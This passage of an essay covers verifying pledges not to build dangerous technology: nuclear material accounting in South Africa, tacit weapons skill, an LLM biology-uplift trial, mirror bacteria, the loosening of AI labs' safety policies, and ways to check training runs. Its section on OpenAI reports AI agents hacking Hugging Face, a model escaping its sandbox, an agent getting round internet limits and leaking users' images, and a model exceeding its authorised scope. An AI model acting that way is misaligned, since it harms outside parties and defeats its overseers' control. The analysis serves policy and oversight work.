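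U-235 in the feed = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the waste

If the product and waste together contain less U-235 than went into the plant, some of the product may be missing. But a plant produces a large amount of waste containing very little U-235, so a tiny error in measuring that waste can hide missing product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant has processed 200 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent U-235, into 90 per cent enriched uranium. If the waste is 0.40 per cent U-235, the plant made about 694 kilograms of product. If the waste is really 0.38 per cent, it made about 739 kilograms. The extra 45 kilograms contain 40 kilograms of U-235, or 1.6 significant quantities.

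In September 1992 the inspectors reported no evidence that the list was incomplete. They also reported "apparent discrepancies" in the U-235 balances at two enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former inspector Olli Heinonen. De Klerk disclosed the bombs in March 1993. The agency then added nuclear weapons experts to the team, and South Africa gave them thousands of pages of documents to help reconstruct what it had made. Once the inspectors counted the uranium used in the weapons, the total was consistent with what the smaller plant could have produced. They were still checking the low-enriched uranium.

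According to South African History Online, the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed in August 1994 that South Africa had dismantled all its bombs. But the agency's statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material. By then South Africa had been under full inspection for nineteen years, although it had accepted the agency's broader inspection rules only in 2002.

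Some doubt remains because consistent records can still be wrong, and the government had destroyed many that could have contradicted them. A book published in the 1990s claimed that South Africa had really made 24 bombs and moved some of them to Israel. President Nelson Mandela rejected this, saying those involved had assured his party that everything had been dismantled. The material balance is better evidence than their assurances. Eighteen more bombs, at one significant quantity each, would have needed another 450 kilograms of U-235, more than ten times the gap in the example above. Errors in measuring waste might hide enough uranium for one bomb, but are unlikely to hide enough for eighteen.

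South Africa kept its uranium, however. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* estimates that it still has between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the government has never published the exact amount (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). If it were all weapons-grade, even 100 kilograms would be more than three significant quantities. South Africa lacks finished bombs, the factory that made them and, perhaps increasingly, people who know how to build one. Outsiders depend on inspectors to notice if it removes any of the uranium.

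### Forgetting how to build a bomb

Tacit knowledge cannot be passed on in writing alone. People learn it by practising, usually alongside someone who already has it, as apprentice surgeons do. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that making nuclear weapons depends heavily on it. If designers stop working and nobody replaces them, they argue, nuclear weapons will have been "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense, because anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, even with the old documents.

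Their evidence comes from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers. The Manhattan Project's physicists expected the hard part to be making plutonium and enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Later programmes had to relearn a good deal. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed about four years after the war to test a copy.

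In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old warheads, but it no longer knew how to make it. It had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and most of the people who knew had retired or left. Relearning the process took several years and tens of millions of dollars. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but it also shows that a rich country with other weapons experts can recover what it has lost.

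One objection is that skill matters less for simple weapons. The United States was confident enough in its gun-type bomb to drop it on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and South Africa never tested its bombs. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had designed a more difficult type of bomb, which the laboratory thought would work. But they did not have to make it, and the argument about tacit knowledge is mostly about making things.

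Another objection is that a country can stop testing without giving up practice. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005) describes this at American laboratories after explosive tests ended. Veteran designers used computer simulations to train successors who would have to maintain weapons they could not test. The training did not fully replace testing, since even a new glue in an old weapon could make the designers worry whether the weapon would still work. A country that wanted to lose the skill would have to close the laboratories as well.

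Spinardi (1998) cautions in *Nuclear Weapons Experts* that people can always dispute how much tacit knowledge matters, and that their positions tend to follow their interests. A laboratory that wants money for testing has a reason to say skills are fading, and so does a government that wants others to think it harmless.

The dispute is difficult to settle because skill has no equivalent of the significant quantity. Inspectors cannot measure what a retired engineer remembers, and a government may not know what its own engineers have forgotten until it asks them to build something. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of skill as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, together with dismantling the institutions and materials that support it. That seems about right, since lost skill probably adds months or years to a breakout time, but outsiders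 should not rely on any particular number.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

Lack of skill is also a barrier for people who have never worked in a laboratory, and a language model might help them overcome it. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous questions were switched off for the study.

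The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no teacher and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without them (6.6 per cent).

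So few people succeeded that we can learn very little from this comparison. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would succeed without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the success rate they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may therefore have made people somewhat less likely to succeed, or more than twice as likely, though they put the chance of some benefit at about 85 per cent. A very large benefit looks unlikely, at least for novices in that setting.

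The details suggest that the models helped a little. People who used them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. With the models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent without, and those with the models finished about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching.

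The trial also shows that some skills are less tacit than experts think. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually develop with a mentor, but more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet for guidance.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. They supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and did not ask anyone to take one project from start to finish. But developers have released considerably stronger models since mid-2025, and users may have become better at getting help from them. The trial therefore gives some reassurance about 2025 but much less about 2026. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who could spot a model's mistakes. Some developers now filter data to try to preserve the barrier.

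### Smallpox outlived its confinement

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign ended it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official stores, in the United States and the Soviet Union. By the mid-1980s no other laboratory was known to have the virus, so almost no one could use it.

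This inability was never quite as complete as it looked. The Soviet Union was one of the two custodians, and Alibek later said its secret programme had produced smallpox as a weapon. In 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at a government research campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus. Because a stock can fit in a cardboard box, it is hard to prove that a list of stocks is complete, even when no government is hiding anything.

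Once scientists could build viruses from synthetic DNA, governments could no longer count on keeping smallpox from returning by guarding the two official stocks of the virus. In 2018 a Canadian team trying to develop a better vaccine reported that it had made horsepox, a related virus not known to be dangerous to people, from synthetic DNA. Critics feared that publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox, while the team thought it only demonstrated what specialists already believed possible.

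When the stocks were first confined, a laboratory without a sample had no practical way to get the virus. Decades of ordinary progress in biology then shortened the breakout time for every capable laboratory. Nobody had to break a promise for this to happen, and inspectors at the two official laboratories would have seen no change.

Some barriers remain. The Canadian team had long experience with this family of viruses, and most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at much easier work. The World Health Organization forbids laboratories to recreate smallpox, and many companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. But someone has to enforce these rules and precautions, whereas the world used to rely more on people being unable to obtain the virus.

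### Mirror bacteria, which nobody can build yet

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses mostly one form of each. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* describes mirror biology as in its infancy.

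In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had previously regarded building one as a long-term goal. As The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains, immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it escaped, it could cause severe infections in people, animals and plants, and perhaps spread without limit.

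The scientists estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would need large investments. Refusal is unusually easy at this stage, since no government has to destroy a stockpile and no company has to withdraw a product. Most of the expected benefits come from single mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. G, as defined earlier, is small for almost everyone.

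The synthetic biologist John Glass says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). People disagree more about how likely the catastrophe is. A mirror bacterium might not spread, because it would find less food it could use. British government science advisers note that its reversed molecules could help it evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells (KZ24, *Опасность зеркальной жизни*). Nobody can settle the question by experiment without building something close to the organism they want to avoid. The scientists who gave the warning think this uncertainty is a reason to refuse, because a release might be impossible to reverse.

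Concern has spread since then. KZ24 reports that scientific advisers to the United Nations secretary-general warned in 2026 that mirror life could have catastrophic consequences. In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to keep anyone anywhere from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss it. *The Economist* has urged countries not to fund such organisms, to control orders for unusual biochemical ingredients, and to restrict AI systems that might help with the research. These are still proposals. The World Health Organization estimates that mirror life is at least about ten years away, but *The Straits Times* warns that progress in synthetic biology and AI is bringing it closer.

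Most of the scientists would permit mirror molecules and forbid a mirror cell that can live and reproduce by itself. That line is clear but very late, because anyone who crosses it already has the organism. Some researchers want to stop earlier, for example before anyone makes a complete mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could not reproduce, and drug developers would like one because it could make large mirror proteins much more easily than chemists can. It would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make, so forbidding it would keep the breakout time long, but it would also mean giving up some of the medicines that made mirror biology attractive.

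## What AI companies have promised not to build, and what became of it

The scientists who oppose mirror bacteria want everyone to refuse to build them before anyone can. AI companies usually promise to act later, when a dangerous capability already exists. They say that once a model shows such a capability, they will guard the model, withhold it or limit who can use it.

A company can decline to train a model, restrict what its own staff do with it, keep it off the market, or forbid customers from using it for certain purposes.

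| What the promise restrains | Example | What exists when it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's 2023 rule against further developing a model whose risk stayed "critical" despite safeguards | A model that reached that level in tests |
| Internal use | Anthropic's 2026 rule that a new model must wait 14 days before it helps to build its successors | A newly trained model |
| Release | OpenAI's 2023 rule against releasing a model whose risk stayed "high" despite safeguards | A model ready for sale |
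| A customer's use | Google's 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance | Tools that other customers may use lawfully |

OpenAI's rule on training comes closest to a refusal to build. But the company would have learned that a model was over the threshold by testing it after training, so the rule could stop only the next round of training. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November 2026 is a rare case of a company holding back before the model exists. The delay is short, though, and doesn't depend on what the model could do.

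A release rule can protect the public from a company's customers, but it offers less protection against the company itself or against thieves, because the weights are on the company's computers and its staff can use them. The breakout time is the time it takes to put a finished model on sale.

### If a model can do X

Most of these promises are if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky described in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or development if Y isn't ready.

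Karnofsky's main example is a model that could talk someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model has the capability if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The developer may then offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store the weights only if terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it can't meet both conditions, it should not release the model or even keep it.

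Nobody can test for the dangerous capability directly, because that would mean asking people to make a weapon. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably not dangerous, but one that does well may not be dangerous either. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer that makes the safeguards compulsory once tests show that a model is close to having the capability. A wide enough buffer could stop a developer before it builds such a model, but if the buffer is too narrow, the developer may not find out that it needed to stop until it already has the model.

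The idea appealed to people who disagreed about how soon dangerous capabilities would arrive. Those who expected them soon would get early safeguards, while those who thought them remote were agreeing to little more than some testing. By the time Karnofsky wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published detailed versions, some firmer than others. Google DeepMind said that if its safeguards weren't ready it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, which left it free to continue.

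Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back for long when a lot of money was at stake, and he wanted regulation to follow. In the meantime, he suggested an escape clause that would let a company drop its commitments if a competitor that ignored them was close to building more capable models. This would keep a careful company from losing the race. But Schelling's house buyer needed a third party who would not let him out of his bet, whereas an escape clause lets any reckless competitor release the company from its promise.

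### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

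Google's pledge resembled a refusal to build because it covered design as well as deployment. But whether it prohibited a system depended on the system's purpose, as under the Biological Weapons Convention, and general-purpose AI is very hard to classify by purpose. A system that finds vehicles in aerial photographs can help a city plan its roads or help an air force choose targets. Outsiders could not inspect Google's contracts, some of which might be secret. Google's own employees were best placed to notice a breach, and they could put pressure on the company by protesting, resigning and making it harder to recruit.

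In February 2025 Google published new principles without the list of forbidden uses, so it could pursue those uses without breaking its pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote in a company blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defence or intelligence work. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it decides whether a given project meets them. Some employees and human rights groups objected, and no regulator or court had grounds to intervene.

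### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge always had an exception. In the first version, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

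The change log in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records other parts that the company loosened. In October 2024 it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing rules. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level of danger before building models at the level below. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model under its new security standard, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal its weights. Each change may have been sensible, but together they made it hard for an outsider to know what would count as a breach.

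In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. It argued in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if one company paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth over safety.

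Williams and Freund describe a third reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold if doing so would trigger an expensive safeguard or even a pause. In the deterrence condition, a larger loss L makes a breach less attractive only if p, the chance of being caught, stays the same. When the promiser runs the tests itself, a larger L may lower p.

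Critics mostly replied that people had relied on the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite, was not at the company when it made the commitments and now thinks they were a mistake. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. They also regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent. It would have shown everyone that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still defends a release will get less attention.

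They nevertheless came to accept the new policy, because they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company would not have kept. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they were right, the old policy protected outsiders less than outsiders believed, so little protection was lost when it changed in February 2026.

The current policy still obliges Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has strong safeguards, in which case Anthropic must match them. Neither obligation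 applies if several companies are close together and some are careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The thresholds have also changed since February. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons required potential damage far beyond COVID-19's. Since May, potential damage comparable to COVID-19's has been enough, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. An outsider who reads that a model falls short of the threshold needs to know which version Anthropic was using.

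Anthropic's employees are the people most likely to notice a breach of its policy. At least 200 of them receive the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risks correctly. Outside experts are also meant to review the risk reports. These checks go much further than what Google offered in 2018. But the board can change the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and the company doesn't have to announce a change before the day it takes effect.

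The policy also relies on public goals that the company sets and assesses itself. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic itself compared this system with the outsiders it pays to find such weaknesses.

Dropping the pledge did Anthropic little harm that an outsider can measure. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and was worth $2 trillion that day, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although the figure soon fell to about $1.3 trillion. Eleven days after the listing, the company paused the general release of new advanced models and announced the later start to pretraining. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*,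 reported that the shares jumped on the news, while people in the AI safety community were increasingly critical of the company. If investors reward a delay, the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears. But investors may have been responding to something else, and Amodei says holding models back has been costly.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its pauses

OpenAI revised its 2023 thresholds in April 2025. A model with "high" capability would need safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability would also need them during development. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

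On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in a post called *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, in a version that declines advanced hacking requests. This did not necessarily break even the 2023 rule, which measured the risk that remained after safeguards. But someone who read that rule in 2023 could reasonably have expected OpenAI to stop developing a model that reached the critical level, rather than finish it and restrict access, as it did in 2026.

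OpenAI did stop some work that year, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, during a test of hacking skills, a group of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

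In further incidents, an agent in a training task got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images, and government websites were accessed without authorisation. In September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models. At the start of December it was still unclear whether that pause had ended, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

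OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company reportedly kept the base model for further training. Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, so OpenAI kept most of what had gone into the product. That may be reasonable if the fault was in the later training. But outsiders can infer little about what OpenAI will build from its decision not to sell this model.

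Outsiders can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but they have to take OpenAI's word that training has stopped. In July, the victim of an attack gave the first public warning, and OpenAI did not know at first what its agents had done. Even a company that means to keep a promise about internal use can therefore break it unknowingly if its monitoring fails.

OpenAI would have faced no penalty for carrying on, except perhaps damage to its reputation, and it says that stopping put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, complain that they had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already raised the idea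 at a staff meeting of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. At the time, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, which may have given it another reason to slow down.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never create superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, than create it in a way that cost humanity control of its future. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people, and wanted companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. To define the thresholds they suggested perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n words that actually came next, then

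perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. A developer can calculate perplexity during training, so a limit on it could in principle stop development before anyone tests for dangerous skills. But perplexity does not show which subjects a model knows. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its own models' values, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from its internal code. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

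### Raising the cost of a broken promise

Governments have tried to make some of these promises harder to break.

| Measure | What it asks of a developer | Does it restrain construction? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents and the risks of internal use | Only if the developer's own framework does |
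| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Similar duties, with faster reporting of incidents | Only if the developer's own framework does |
| Illinois's SB 315 (passed in 2026) | Similar transparency, with an outside audit | Not directly |
| EU AI Act (enforceable against makers of general-purpose models since August 2026) | Test the largest models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Partly, through a voluntary code |

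President Trump signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with access much like an employee's. If the companies admit such testers, the accord could improve the chance of catching a breach, but the only penalty it adds is embarrassment.

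California's law is stronger because it makes a company's published framework legally binding. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about 13 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law gives cautious lawyers a reason to have their companies promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate document for its legal obligations, so the law may not cover every pledge in its better-known policy.

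New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version its legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban. The ban would not have applied to training such a model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the Illinois law with the other two as transparency legislation. The Illinois law's audit addresses a weakness, since the developer is no longer the only judge of its own conduct. But the auditor checks a company against the company's own framework, and can't do much if that framework promises very little.

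The European Union can impose a much larger L. The European Commission can demand access to a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has it. Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under the code, signatories may continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable.

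That commitment covers building models, and a regulator backs it. But each company defines what is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge its reasoning. The law applies to models that companies put on the European market, so it may largely not cover a company that trains a model and keeps it for its own research.

Industry proposals have been moving towards limits on development itself. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. None of these would stop a training run. By October the company was saying that rules against dangerous releases might also need to cover the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei asked for legal speed limits to keep AI from improving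 itself without human involvement. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small voluntary step in that direction.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He argues that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices by its example. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the same company also pulls the others into a faster race, and that its own safety standard is still "woefully inadequate". Anthropic plans to publish its framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, the month it intends to start pretraining its next model.

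## Checking a limit on AI while the model is being trained

If Anthropic starts pretraining its next model in January 2027 as planned, outsiders will mostly have to take the company's word for when the run began and how large it is. In principle they could learn a lot for themselves, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The chips need a large building, a lot of electricity, cooling, and fast cables between them so they can all work on one model.

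Training a large model leaves evidence. Satellites can photograph the data centre and its power lines. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so investigators can trace many of them from there to the buyer. Inside, meters show how much power the chips draw, network equipment carries the data they exchange, and the operator's software logs which jobs ran and when. The staff who planned the training run also know what it was for.

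Daley calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event", and evidence of it appears before the model is finished. But a satellite photograph of a data centre, like one of a Soviet vaccine plant, doesn't show what the people inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model one day and run an existing one for customers the next. An outsider needs evidence from inside the data centre to tell which is happening, but that evidence may also reveal how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis and which sites do national security work.

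### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors. The first is to confirm that a developer's declarations are true, for example that a model came from the declared code and data. The second is to confirm that the developer has left nothing out, whether on chips the inspectors know about or in a data centre they don't know exists. Inspectors in South Africa faced the same two tasks with enriched uranium and found the second much harder.

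Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six "layers" of verification, each of which they think could eventually be enough on its own. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it could detect | What it might expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Potentially everything the chips compute | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably get around them |
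| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Parts of the model and the training method | Not ready |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | The timing and scale of the work, and samples of code and data | Not ready |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a member of staff knows about | Whatever that person discloses | Could start soon |
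| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Trade secrets, if the questions stray | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Anything the spies find | Agencies can do it already |

In the first layer, each chip would log traces of its work, and inspectors would compare these with the declaration. This would give the most detailed view, but inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, and its owner would have plenty of time to tamper with it. Some chips now in use may be too insecure to keep.

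Chips that share a training run have to exchange results constantly, and a network tap copies this traffic. A computer that both sides guard then checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. Engineers could add some versions of the tap to existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware.

A power meter shows roughly how hard the chips are working but not what they are computing, so inspectors would also rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted computer. If the samples match and the declared work accounts for the power used, the developer has little computing capacity left for anything else. A dishonest developer might write code that passes the sample checks while hiding other work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Proving which data a developer used is also difficult.

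Ideally, the equipment in all three technical layers should give inspectors only a verdict. The third column of the table shows what else they might learn if that protection failed.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies need no new technology. Vladimir Pasechnik revealed more about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, than satellites had, but he defected 15 years after it was set up, and a smaller project might never have a defector. A small, loyal team could defeat all three methods, so the six layers of verification are less independent than they appear.

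The technical layers were still far from ready in the second half of 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that no AI verification technology is mature and that, even by some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide are working on the problem.

### Inspectors in the meantime

Where the technology isn't ready, governments could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing security cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

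Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. Chips that train a model together exchange updates to its weights, which contain far more data than a text reply to a customer. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a finished model but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the cables, but not to the code. The operator could undo the limit by connecting faster cables, so someone would have to keep monitoring the connections.

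In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart also estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring device in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. IFP's account suggests this has not happened, perhaps because so few people work on it.

Physical inspection avoids the technical problem but makes the political one worse. The data centres may also serve armies and intelligence agencies, so inspections that reassure one government may expose the other's secrets, as in Iraq. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments already badly want an agreement. Inspections could make that agreement workable, but they are unlikely to persuade a reluctant government to sign it.

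### How long a forbidden run takes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligence could easily cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

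The time a run takes is

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Suppose that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A thousand of them perform 4 × 10¹⁷, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the times for other clusters if chips lose no efficiency as a cluster grows. In practice they lose some, so the largest clusters would take somewhat longer.

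| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

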